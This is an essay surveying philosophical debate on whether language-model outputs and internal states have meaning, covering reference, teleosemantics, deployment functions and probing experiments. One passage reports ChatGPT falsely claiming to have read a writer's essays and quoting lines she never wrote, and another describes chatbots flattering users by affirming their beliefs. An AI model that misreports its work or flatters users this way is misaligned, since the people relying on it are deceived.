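They suggest that a language model's sentences hold together because of what they call intelligibility. A string is intelligible if somebody could understand it by following the conventions of English. Models trained on intelligible text print mostly intelligible text, and they would print gibberish if they had been trained on gibberish. So a model's words get their meanings from earlier uses, and its sentences are coherent because the training texts were. A sentence doesn't have to be true to be meaningful. A model that prints "Shakespeare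 was born in 2023" has printed a false statement about Shakespeare, not nonsense.

The random generator from the opening calculation fails on both counts, since it picks tokens from a list without arranging them. Other programs fall in between. One that chooses each word based only on the word before it might print "Shakespeare wrote plays", because "wrote" often follows "Shakespeare" and "plays" often follows "wrote". Lederman and Mahowald doubt that its longer sentences mean anything, since only the verb connects "plays" with "Shakespeare". It is hard to say exactly how much connection is enough, and they offer only a rough test.

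Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning, but they say this is because a copier preserves what an author meant. Someone who copied out Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* by hand could make so many mistakes that the result no longer had Carson's meanings. They also deny that models respond to intelligibility at all. Suppose a community spoke English*, a language with the same grammar as English but wildly different word meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same parameters as one trained on our texts, and would print the same strings.

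But this doesn't count against inherited meaning. Speakers of English* would understand the strings their model printed, just as we understand ours, so each model's text would be intelligible in the language it had learned from. An externalist about reference should expect this result. The two women in the Twin Earth case use "water" for different liquids, and we still take both to be talking about something.

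### A new name for a new thing

A language model can apparently introduce a new name, which a photocopier never does. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and state some facts. It produced a passage about "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But if the model did the task correctly, nobody in the training data had used the name for him, so its reference can't have been inherited from earlier uses.

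In their other example, which they think models can carry out, someone asks a model to draw a new picture out of typed characters, name its parts and describe them. The parts didn't exist until the model printed them, so no earlier use of any name could lead back to them.

Chatbots sometimes cite articles that don't exist, and the invented titles, like the name "Zeus", refer to nothing. So we can't solve the problem by saying that every new name in a model's output refers to something. A good account has to explain why "Marion Starlight" is different from these titles.

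Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the human intentions behind a model's new name could come from somewhere other than the training text. One possible source is the people who score a model's answers in later training, but models without that training can probably make up names well enough too. Another is the user, who asked for the name and perhaps intends it to refer to whoever fits the description. But they think that if a program generating random requests happened to produce this one, the reply would still be about Robespierre.

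The most promising source, in their view, is the reader. A simple version says that words mean what readers would take them to mean, but then a sentence written by the wind would mean as much as one written by a person. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose a more careful version, in which the right interpretation is the one that gives the interpreter the most knowledge. This excludes the wind's marks, which are too random to teach anyone anything. But it seems to include the frog's croak, since people could learn from it that rain was coming.

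Lederman and Mahowald think the problem disappears if language models have intentions, because a model could then introduce a name as people do. They appeal to interpretationism, and count an explanation of behaviour as good if it is accurate, covers a wide range of situations and doesn't take too much calculation. If a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, the model will probably print that Lu teaches students and reads French. It is much easier to predict this by supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor than by working through billions of parameters. They treat the invented names as some evidence that models have such states. They also have some sympathy for the more modest response that only the invented names are meaningless.

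Descriptions might offer another solution. Kripke allowed people to introduce a name by describing its bearer, and Koch thinks a language model could in principle do this. Suppose a model prints, "I'll call the tower on the left Aldo." If "the tower on the left" has inherited its ordinary meaning, it already picks out part of the picture, and the sentence seems to attach the name to that part. An invented article title, however, has no bearer because nothing fits its accompanying description.

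A new name can refer to a new thing without anyone intending to attach that particular name to it. A digital camera, for example, labels each new photograph with a number, and the label refers to that photograph although nobody had it in mind. But people did design the numbering scheme, whereas no engineer wrote a rule for how a language model should name towers. The model's way of introducing names comes from the many people in its training data who wrote "I'll call it" and then gave a name. Anyone who thinks that inherited practice can replace intention for old names therefore has some reason to think that it can do so for new ones.

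### A low bar

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe the dispute as a conflict between three claims: chatbot text is meaningful, text is meaningful only if its producer has communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that chatbot text is meaningful, while interpretationists can accept that chatbots have communicative intentions. Stone and Stojnić instead reject the claim that meaning requires such intentions, which they think is false even of text that people produce. They call meaning a "low bar" that a chatbot can clear without having a mind.

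Stone and Stojnić argue that people who criticise chatbots rely on the meaning of what chatbots print. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published a conversation in which she asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised essays it hadn't retrieved. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it replied that it had read every word and quoted lines she had never written. We can't say that these replies were false, or that they flattered her, without knowing what they meant. Stone and Stojnić stress that calling a sentence meaningful is therefore not a way of praising it.

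A sceptic can say instead that ChatGPT printed strings that English speakers would naturally take as claims to have read the essays, and that people who took them that way would end up with false beliefs. Stone and Stojnić find this kind of description cumbersome, and they worry that it would eventually turn all meaning, including that of human speech, into something that readers make up. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reject that conclusion, because they think human speakers do have the required intentions. So the argument shows that scepticism is awkward but doesn't refute it.

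The other argument relies on cases where people say something they didn't mean. A doctor wants a patient called Mary to have her medicine at 6 p.m. He looks at his watch, points to Room 9 and tells the nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and his watch stopped an hour ago, at 4 p.m. If the nurse gives Jane the medicine at 7 p.m., she can fairly say she followed his instructions. The doctor's words meant something other than what he had in mind.

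This seems to conflict with the case of Sita, whose intention determined what "bat" meant despite the obvious interpretation. Perhaps a speaker's intention determines the sense of an ambiguous word, while a pointing gesture can determine who "she" refers to regardless of what the speaker intends. In any case, the doctor did intend to speak English and give an instruction. His mistake shows that meaning can differ from what a speaker intends, but not that there can be meaning without any intention.

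Sleep talkers are a better example. A sleeper who mumbles "The train leaves at nine" isn't trying to tell anybody anything, but it would be strange to deny that the words are English or that they are about a train. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that the sleeper's concepts still produced the words. But requiring that concepts produce the words is much weaker than requiring a wish to communicate, and it moves the question from the speaker's aims to the mechanism that produces the sentence. Stone and Stojnić also emphasise mechanism, together with social conventions, in their account of human speech.

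Stone and Stojnić disagree with Wheeler about the role of designers' intentions. The engineers behind an automatic display at a railway station decide what each message will report, so its meaning comes directly from them. But when ChatGPT referred to Guinzburg's essays as "those pieces", no designer had decided that it should refer to them or chosen those words to do it. Stone and Stojnić seem to be right about particular sentences. Wheeler needs designers to have only a general intention that the system use English properly, but it is doubtful that this could settle what "those pieces" refers to.

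### What is left to dispute?

The remaining disagreement about word meaning is narrower than these papers' titles suggest. Nearly everyone accepts that a model's outputs, unlike an ant's trail, can be traced causally to people's use of English, and that readers can learn from them. The dispute is about what makes a mark an English word. The ant's marks, like the poem in the sand, count only if a word is just a type of shape, whereas a trained model's output also counts if each use of a word has to descend from earlier uses. David Kaplan held the stricter view that a sound or mark is a use of a certain word because the speaker intends to repeat that word. Stone and Stojnić illustrate this with "racket", which is two words, one for sports equipment and one for a loud noise. On Kaplan's view, a system without intentions that prints "racket" has used neither word.

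The answer may also vary from word to word. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, suggests that names get their reference most naturally from chains of communication, and colour words from how a model's internal representations are organised. If so, showing that "Madrid" refers to Madrid in a model's output wouldn't show that "red" refers to the colour red.

Speaker meaning raises a different problem, which Koch, like Stone and Stojnić, deliberately sets aside. Stone and Stojnić doubt that chatbots have the intentions towards an audience that Grice's account requires. Training favours outputs that people rate highly, which isn't the same as aiming to convey a particular claim. A flattering chatbot might answer "Yes, it's P" to a user who believes P, whether or not P is true. An interpretationist could say that the chatbot does have an intention, which is to please the user.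 Settling this would require a theory of mind, whereas the dispute about "Madrid" mostly concerns the theory of language.

One can hold that a chatbot's sentence is true and that nobody has asserted it. In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green (2025) calls Koch's appeal to causal chains needlessly controversial and proposes an alternative inspired by J. L. Austin, who studied what people do by speaking, such as promising and warning. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch (2025) defends the causal account and objects to Green's alternative.

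If a chatbot asserts nothing, then someone who believes its answers isn't taking anyone's word for them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this and admit that it leaves open how people gain knowledge from such answers. A traveller who reads on a chatbot's screen that the last train leaves at 11.40 may be relying on it as she would on a clock, which can be reliable without telling her anything in the way a station guard would. If the train has already gone, the sentence was false, provided its words had their usual meanings. Whether anyone told her something false depends on whether the chatbot can make assertions or was speaking for the company that runs it.

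## Could training or use give a model's internal states content?

When someone asks a chatbot whether grapefruit juice is safe to drink with the cholesterol drug simvastatin, a pattern of activation forms in the network as it processes the word "grapefruit". The chatbot's answer may be about the fruit, because the chatbot inherited the word from people who use it for the fruit. But that wouldn't settle what the pattern represents, or whether it represents anything. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, addresses whether such patterns represent things like grapefruits and governments or only words and syntactic structures.

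What an internal state represents affects what counts as a mistake. Suppose the training texts often repeated the false claim that grapefruit juice is safe with simvastatin, and the network formed a pattern linking the two accordingly. The pattern is accurate if it represents only how people use the word "grapefruit", because people did write that, but it is wrong if it represents the fruit.

Doubts that a system could learn what words stand for from text alone are older than language models. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined a system that knows no language and has to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. It could look up one string of shapes and find another, but nothing in the dictionary would connect the shapes with what they stand for. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that many proposed solutions only connect one representation with another.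 If a network links "grapefruit" with "citrus" or with a stored image of the fruit, we can still ask what makes "citrus" or the image about anything.

### How training could select a state

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026) give two conditions for a state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because carrying this information helped the system persist or reproduce.

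Text can supply the information indirectly. Grapefruit juice affected patients, doctors noticed and wrote articles about it, and the articles ended up in the training data. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium depend on equally indirect links. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, raises the difficulty that people often write about things that are absent, long gone or fictional. The word "grapefruit" in a text is poor evidence that a grapefruit is near the writer. But a network might instead pick up general information, such as that grapefruits are sour and interact with some drugs, and what people write about these matters depends to some extent on the fruit.

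Training could select an internal state for the information it carries. Suppose a network processes a passage about simvastatin and gives "juice" a probability of only 0.02 after "grapefruit", but the next word is "juice". A common measure of the error is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave the actual next word, so the error is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. The training program adjusts the parameters to reduce this error. If the probability rises to 0.6, the error falls to about 0.5. Over many passages, parameters that produce a different pattern for "grapefruit" than for "lemon" or "hammer" improve the predictions, and later adjustments tend to preserve them. The finished network then produces the pattern partly because of the information it carries. On this view, carrying that information is the pattern's function, and a pattern that fails to do so misrepresents. Philosophers call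 this kind of function etiological, because it depends on how the thing came about. The conference abstract lists Patrick Butlin among those who apply the idea to AI.

Training preserves a model's parameters, but the model computes its activations anew for each input. Similarly, natural selection preserved the frog's visual system, not the individual firings of a cell within it.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also compare training with evolution. They don't think it matters that mutations are random whereas training changes the parameters in whichever direction reduces the error. They seem right, since many teleosemantic theorists already allow learning to confer functions, and learning isn't random either. These theorists have good reason to allow it, since, as *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) points out, people care a great deal about iPads, which played no part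 in the evolution of our species.

Selection is one of five conditions that Goldstein and Levinstein take from existing theories and apply to language models. The other four are that a system's states carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, and mirror the structure of what they represent. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that there is good evidence for all five, much of it from experiments on networks' internal states. They also discuss less favourable results, including signs that a network trained on a board game chooses its moves by thousands of narrow rules. They accept that some conditions come in degrees, so even a robot vacuum cleaner might satisfy a few of them slightly.

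Their comparison with evolution makes it plausible that training gives a network's states functions of some kind. But a state could help reduce the prediction error by tracking only words, so having a function is not enough to make the grapefruit pattern about the fruit.

### Does predicting text select for anything beyond text?

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, which is called pre-training. Williams argues that the probability of a word, given the words before it, drives the adjustments to the model at this stage. True continuations are often probable, but pre-training does not penalize a probable continuation for being false.

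Suppose that 100 training passages contain the words "The capital of Australia is", and that 60 continue with "Canberra" and 40, mistakenly, with "Sydney". A network that can't tell the two groups of passages apart does best by giving the names probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Its average error is then about 0.67:

−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) ≈ 0.67

If the network gave Canberra a probability of 0.99 and Sydney 0.01, its average error would be about 1.85. Training would then lower the probability of Canberra, the correct answer, towards the proportion of the texts that name it.

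Training would have produced exactly the same network if grapefruit had been harmless but the texts had been the same, and a different network if the texts had changed but the fruit had not. This suggests that training selected the grapefruit pattern for its connection with texts. But a pharmacy student who learns about grapefruit from a textbook would also have formed the same belief if the fruit had been harmless and the book had said the same thing, and her belief is still about grapefruit. So learning through text doesn't by itself prevent a learner's states from being about the world. A critic could answer that the student can already use words to deal with things around her, and that the textbook builds on this ability. A network in pre-training has no such ability.

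Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world could be a model's *means* of predicting the next word. The frog shows how this might work. Natural selection favoured the frog's ancestors only for leaving descendants, but the cell in its visual system represents food, or something small and dark, rather than descendants, because finding such things was a means of leaving descendants.

Williams accepts that this is possible. If a text seems to come from someone bad at geography, a model might start from a country's real capital and adjust its prediction towards a likely mistake. In the Australian example, if all 40 mistaken passages came from schoolchildren's essays, a model that did this could predict both groups of passages well. But it could do equally well by learning which name tends to follow in essays and which in atlases, without keeping track of the real capital. So the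 prediction task doesn't determine which method a model uses.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also think, more tentatively, that prediction alone may sometimes be enough to give a model's internal states content, especially in areas with strict rules. Suppose a network learns to continue lists of legal moves in a board game. The earlier moves determine where every piece is, which determines which moves are legal, so keeping track of the board is an excellent way to predict the list. The connection between grapefruits and the next word in an article about breakfast is less strict.

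A model as a whole might represent something different from what its parts represent. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant draws on philosophers' accounts of how scientific models represent their subjects. He concludes that a language model represents a class of appropriate texts that its makers have constructed, rather than directly representing the world or the structure of a language. People mostly use the model to generate fictitious members of that class. Even if he is right, one state inside the model might still track grapefruits as a way of producing appropriate text about them.

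Training on pictures and sounds wouldn't remove the difficulty. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a "sensorigraph", which records everything a person senses and does over a lifetime, and a network that learns to predict how such recordings continue. The network would connect the word "grapefruit" with the look of the fruit and the movements used to peel it. But like a language model, it would only predict records of other people's interactions with the world. They conclude that a network needs the right history of selection, whatever kind of data it receives.

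### What feedback adds

In the feedback training that usually follows, Williams explains, raters choose between pairs of the chatbot's answers, and a separate network learns from those choices how to score answers. If the developers ask the raters to prefer honest and helpful answers, a reply that recommends grapefruit juice to a patient taking simvastatin should lose marks because it is false and dangerous, even if the same words would have come next on many websites. Williams agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that this pushes training towards states that carry information about the world.

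Williams illustrates the difference by supposing that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but for a while few people hear about it and nobody retrains the model. When asked for Poland's capital, the model still succeeds by answering "Warsaw" if its task is to predict what people write, but that answer is now a mistake if feedback has given it the task of answering factual questions correctly.

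Raters also make mistakes. If they all believed that the juice was safe, feedback would reward the false answer, and training would reflect the raters' opinions about the fruit rather than the fruit itself, just as training on the texts did. But a process can select for something without detecting it perfectly. If raters often mark answers down for being false, and can do so because they know some of the facts, then truth helps explain which states survive training. Some feedback doesn't depend on opinion. When a model writes a computer program, for example, an automatic check can run the program to test whether it works.

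When Coelho Mollo and Millière summarised their argument on a philosophy blog, one reader objected that any meaning in such a system comes from the people who write the texts, set the targets and interpret the results. The raters' judgements are already about things, but so are a shepherd's, and when she selects and trains dogs to notice straying sheep, a dog can notice one without anyone interpreting its brain. People can help select a state without that state getting its content from their thoughts. The comparison is imperfect because a puppy can see sheep before anyone trains it, whereas the network's states would have to get all their content from training.

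Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects to applying teleosemantics to language models at all. The theory became credible by explaining animals without language, which natural selection shaped for activities like feeding and fleeing. Cojocariu thinks it loses that credibility when applied to systems that training selects for using language adequately. The objection is fair against the claim that pre-training is enough, since a sentence can be adequate as language and still be false. It is less convincing for training that rewards accuracy, and it may not apply to some robots. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent models that learn from images, language, and a robot's own movements and bodily states. Training preserves some of these models' states because they help the robot choose actions that have the right effects.

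Suppose a model goes through both stages, and the grapefruit pattern forms during pre-training and barely changes under feedback. The pattern might have survived because it helped the model give true answers, or only because no rater ever saw an answer about grapefruit. In the second case, its survival would be no more evidence of a function than the grip of the man who couldn't let go of the electric pole. A model's internal states could therefore differ in content depending on which of them feedback tested.

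### Do matching structures show what a model represents?

Researchers have found that relations among a model's activations often mirror relations in the world. In some models, for example, words for similar colours produce similar activations. Williams asks whether such structural correspondences could make the activations about colours and not only about colour words.

A correspondence between a model's internal states and the world isn't enough to give those states content, because it might be a coincidence, like the match between the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade and the geography of India. It can also be a by-product of another correspondence. People use "red" and "orange" in similar contexts because the colours are similar, so a network that mirrored only how the words are used would also mirror the similarity between the colours.

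Like Shea, Williams therefore requires that the model exploit the correspondence to perform its task. To test whether a network relies on a correspondence with the world or with patterns of words in text, he proposes changing each correspondence separately. Suppose "Sydney" appears near "Australia" in texts more often than "Canberra" does. Experimenters could adjust the network's activations to fit the real relation between countries and capitals more closely, and then adjust them to fit how often the words appear together instead. If the first change improved performance more, this would be evidence that the network relies on a correspondence with the actual capitals.

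What counts as better performance depends on the network's task. Williams would judge a network with only pre-training by how well it predicts text, and a network with feedback training by whether its answers are true. So the experiment can't replace an account of functions, because researchers have to know what a network is supposed to do before they can say which match helps it succeed.

Comparing one model with another doesn't provide this account either. In a 2024 paper, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that large AI models are becoming more alike internally because they are all approaching the structure of a single reality, an idea they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Their method compares the patterns of similarity within each network. If the activations for "grapefruit" are much closer to those for "lemon" than to those for "hammer" in both networks, the networks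 match to that extent, even if their activations look quite different.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, reply that such agreement doesn't determine what either network represents. The networks might agree because both track fruit, because both track words for fruit, or because both track something else that correlates with them. This is Fodor's disjunction problem again, and adding more networks that behave alike doesn't solve it. They think we also need to know which states carry the content, how the rest of the system uses those states, and how they contribute to success and failure.

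Some of the agreement may be accidental. Landau and Keren report a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, which found that larger models provide more opportunities for spurious matches. For example, if each comparison has a 1% chance of matching by luck, 100 independent comparisons have about a 63% chance of producing at least one lucky match (1 − 0.99^100), and 1,000 should produce about ten. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance matches, many of the reported similarities disappeared, though some of the more local ones remained.

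The grapefruit pattern may also represent neither the fruit nor the word. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's states may have contents that don't match human concepts, because its training and what counts as success for it are so unlike ours. One pattern might track things that are sour, common at breakfast and likely to appear in warnings about medicines. We would probably call it the grapefruit pattern because we used grapefruit as our example.

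### Functions from use

According to the conference abstract, etiological functions are the wrong kind for AI systems. Animals evolved, but AI systems are artefacts that people make and use for their own purposes, so perhaps those purposes matter more than the training. On this proposal, a system has the *deployment function* of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. If a pharmacy deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering them is its function, even if it was trained only to predict text.

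But nobody at the pharmacy, or at the company that trained the model, gave the grapefruit pattern a function. The abstract describes C. Hurshman's objection that the parts of such networks can't get functions from engineers' intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the parts work. Unlike a watchmaker, who knows what each gear is for, engineers don't plan these parts, which take shape during training.

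The abstract's answer uses the example of ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater. Certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but they wanted the concrete to survive in the sea, and the plates helped. So, according to the abstract, forming the plates was a function of the minerals. In general, a part has a deployment function if it contributes to what people want the system to do. If a pattern in a chatbot helps it answer questions correctly by carrying information about grapefruit, then carrying that information is the pattern's function, even if no one has noticed the pattern.

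This account allows for error. The chatbot is supposed to give correct answers, so if a part that normally helps by carrying information about grapefruit fails to do so on some occasion, it is malfunctioning and misrepresents. The abstract contrasts this with a weaker notion of function, on which a part's function is just its causal role in the system. On that notion, a part that stopped helping would have a different role, but the change would not count as a failure.

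Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside networks, usually to predict how a system will fail and to make it work better at its present tasks. The abstract's main argument against etiological functions is that what training once selected a part for is largely irrelevant to these aims. The argument is convincing when a researcher wants to know which part to repair, but less so when she wants to know where a mistake came from. If a chatbot recommends grapefruit juice to simvastatin patients, its training texts are an obvious place to look for the cause.

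Deployment functions also don't settle by themselves whether the pattern is about the fruit or the word. The example of the concrete suggests that only one property of the minerals made it durable, but the grapefruit pattern carries information about both the fruit and what people write about it. Either connection might explain how the pattern helps the chatbot answer correctly. The pharmacy's purpose makes the truth of the answers matter, but we would still need something like Williams's experiment to find out which connection makes them true.

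Content that depends on people's purposes also looks derived. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) considers the bent metal strip in a simple thermostat. The strip has the function of measuring temperature because somebody put it there to do that, so it represents temperature *for us*. It would seem to lose this function if we used the thermostat for something else. Deployment functions could make a model's states represent in the same sense. That may be all interpretability researchers need, but it wouldn't give the states original aboutness, because what they represented would depend on people's purposes.

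### The same weights by training and by chance

Imagine a chatbot, trained with feedback, that has 100 billion parameters, or "weights", each stored as 16 binary digits. A machine then sets every digit of a second network of the same design by tossing a coin. The chance that it would produce an exact copy is 1 in 2^1,600,000,000,000, a number with about 480 billion digits. If it did, the two networks would respond to every input in the same way, so both would tell a patient on simvastatin to avoid grapefruit juice.

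On the training account, the two networks differ in content. The trained network's grapefruit pattern may represent the fruit, because training kept the parameters that produce it for that reason. The chance network's pattern represents nothing, since no process selected it. It still depends reliably on the word the user types, so on a theory based on information alone, it might represent the word. But the chance network's connection between grapefruit and simvastatin is a coincidence, because no trial of the drug, article or rater influenced its parameters.

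The deployment account also gives the chance network's states no content as long as nobody uses the network. But if a pharmacy installs it to answer questions, its states immediately acquire deployment functions, because these don't depend on how the system was trained. The pharmacy doesn't have to know that the grapefruit pattern exists, whereas the passer-by adopted the ant's line as a picture of one particular man.

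The deployment account can ignore history only if it uses a weaker notion of information than Dretske's. The grapefruit pattern is supposed to help the chatbot by carrying information about grapefruit, but on Dretske's definition a coincidental match carries no information. If the abstract uses the word in that sense, the chance network's pattern can't have this function, however useful the network is. The pattern can have it if a mere match is enough. For example, we could check the network's answers about 1,000 pairs of foods and drugs and find that 950 were right, which would be a real correlation across those pairs even though only luck produced it.

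On either account, a network's weights alone are not enough to give its internal states content. Two networks with identical weights can differ in content because only one was trained in a certain way, or because someone uses only one of them. This agrees with the argument that the accidental map's shape was not enough to make it about London.

Using the chance network does not necessarily give its states etiological functions. Swampman would begin learning at once, but a language model's parameters usually stay fixed while people use it, so the chance network could answer questions for years without learning anything. People might still select the whole network. If the pharmacy tried many networks and kept copying this one because its answers about medicines were right, a defender of etiological functions could say that the copies had been selected for those answers.

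When a company copies the trained network's weights to another computer, by contrast, the two files match because one came from the other. The copy inherits the original's training history, much as a frog inherits its visual system from its ancestors, so on the training account its states can have the same content as the original's.

Every experiment on the activations of the trained network and its chance duplicate would give the same result for both. A defender of the abstract's argument could take this to show that training history doesn't help explain what the networks do now. A defender of the training account can agree that the weights explain each answer, but still ask why the weights fit the facts about grapefruit. The explanation for the trained network involves grapefruit, patients, doctors and raters, but nothing explains the chance network's fit. Whether this difference matters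 depends partly on whether content is supposed to explain how a system behaves or why its behaviour fits the world.

### A new job for an old model

The two accounts can also disagree about an ordinary model that someone uses for a new purpose. Suppose a travel agency uses a model that has had only pre-training to answer customers' questions about capital cities. Poland then moves its capital to Kraków, and the model keeps answering "Warsaw". This answer succeeds by the standard of the model's training, because people still mostly write "Warsaw", but fails by the standard of its deployment.

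Here the deployment account matches what customers would say, and it also fits how we judge other instruments. Walkers can use a barometer to measure altitude, because air pressure falls as they climb. If a storm approaches while they are sitting still, the pressure falls and the barometer seems to show that they have gone up. Its reading is accurate for pressure but wrong for altitude. The makers may have built it to forecast the weather, but the reading still misleads walkers who are using it to find their way in fog.

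This doesn't imply that the content of the model's internal state has changed. The agency's customers need a correct answer, and "Warsaw" is wrong whatever that state represents. A defender of the training account could say that the state accurately represents what people write about Poland, and that the agency was wrong to rely on it for geography. Similarly, a clerk who correctly reads an out-of-date map might give a visitor the wrong directions.

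The deployment account also has to cover models that do several jobs at once. A pharmacy might use a chatbot to answer questions about medicines, while a publisher uses the same model only to find misprints. The publisher needs the model to recognise that "grapefriut" is a mistake, not to know how grapefruit affects patients. The same pattern, with the same causes and effects inside the network, might then represent the fruit for the pharmacy and only the word for the publisher. Dennett would probably not object, since he allowed a drinks machine's state to change its content when someone shipped the machine to Panama. But a researcher would have to find out who was using the model before she could say what the pattern was about. On the training account, the pattern has the same content for both customers, though it may be hard to discover which stage of training gave it that content.

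## How can experiments tell representation from coincidental match?

In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed able to do arithmetic. When someone asked him for 7 × 2, he tapped his hoof fourteen times. He was responding to small cues that his handler gave unintentionally. His taps didn't match the right answers by coincidence, but they depended on the handler's behavior rather than on numbers. Similarly, the "grapefruit" pattern inside a chatbot might track grapefruits or only what people write about them, and the chatbot could give the same answers either way.

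Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, uses the horse Hans to criticise a group at Microsoft who took GPT-4's answers to show "sparks" of general intelligence. The group adapted tests that psychologists use on people. When a child passes such a test, we also have evidence from evolution and brain studies that the child's inner processes are much like an adult's. We have no such evidence about a language model, so Grzankowski recommends looking inside it. Behaviour can still be revealing, as when Hans failed questions that the questioner couldn't answer. But when two explanations predict nearly the same behaviour, it makes sense to look at the mechanism.

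### Reading a network with a probe

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a property off a network's activations. Suppose they want to know whether a network registers which words are nouns. They run the network on thousands of sentences, save one layer's activation at each word, and label each word as a noun or not. They train the probe to predict the labels from the activations on most of the sentences, then test it on the rest. The network's own parameters stay fixed throughout.

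The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the activation at "waltzes" were (0.5, 2, −1), the weights were (2, 1, −1), and the probe answered "noun" for any sum above zero. The sum would be 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the probe would answer "noun". Real activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. A more powerful kind of probe is a small neural network.

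Testing the probe on the held-back sentences rules out plain luck. If its answers were coin tosses, the chance of getting at least 900 of 1,000 new words right would be less than 1 in 10^150. But a probe can succeed for other reasons that have little to do with what the network represents.

A network may contain information that it doesn't use. A postmark shows where a letter came from, and an inspector could learn to read postmarks very accurately, but the postman delivers the letter without looking at the postmark. Similarly, an activation might differ between nouns and verbs even though nothing later in the network responds to the difference.

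A probe may also succeed by learning the task itself. If the activations recorded only how each word is spelled, a powerful probe could still learn from its labels that "table" is a noun, and the knowledge of grammar would then be in the probe, not in the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input.

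### Control tasks

To measure how much a probe can do by itself, Hewitt and Liang gave it a second task with meaningless answers. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary receives a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs, so if "cat" receives label 17, the right answer for "cat" is always 17. Grammar is no help in predicting these labels. A probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The gap between its two scores is its selectivity:

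selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, a language network from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe did only 0.1 points better on the real task, but it could memorise almost any labels. When they cut the hidden layer to 10 units, the probe still scored 97.2% on parts of speech, but its control score fell to 80.6%.

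Hewitt and Liang also probed a network that had never learned to combine words in context, although its input still identified each word. A linear probe predicted parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, less than a percentage point below its score on ELMo's first layer. This is unsurprising, because a word's identity is often enough to predict its part of speech, but anyone who saw only the score might have concluded that the network understood grammar. Hewitt and Liang therefore suggest thinking of a probe as a craftsperson, whose results depend on skill as well as materials, rather than as a thermometer.

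*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for not looking much like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a different kind of probe, which scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success with random labels must come from the probe alone. Activations that identify each word clearly also make random labels easier to learn.

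The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to indicate that the activations genuinely encode the property. This is reasonable if "encode" means carrying the information in a form that is easy to read. But information can be easy to read without affecting what the network does. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the network's behavior changes.

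### Harding's three conditions

In one of Jacqueline Harding's examples, the language network BERT wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. To test this, we need to know what it would be for BERT to represent a word as a verb. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding suggests that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. She proposes tests for all three conditions.

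Her test for information is whether a probe succeeds. She connects this test with Shea's requirement that a correlation should hold for a single underlying reason and not by coincidence. The sign of such a correlation is that it extends to new cases, and testing the probe on the held-back sentences checks for this.

To test for use, researchers make an *ablation*: they reduce the information about the property in an activation, leave everything else in it alone, and see whether the network's output gets worse. Harding measures the reduction by how uncertain a probe becomes, using entropy:

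H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

If a probe gives "singular" a probability of 0.99 and "plural" 0.01, the entropy of its output is about 0.08 bits. If it gives each 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two options. One probe may miss information that another can detect, so she requires the uncertainty to rise for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for how the rest of the network reads the activation.

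The output must also get worse in the way we would expect. Suppose a network is continuing "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. Researchers then try to remove the information about singular and plural. If the network now gives each word 50%, this is evidence that it was using that information. If it gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, it still distinguishes singular from plural, and the researchers have probably disturbed something else.

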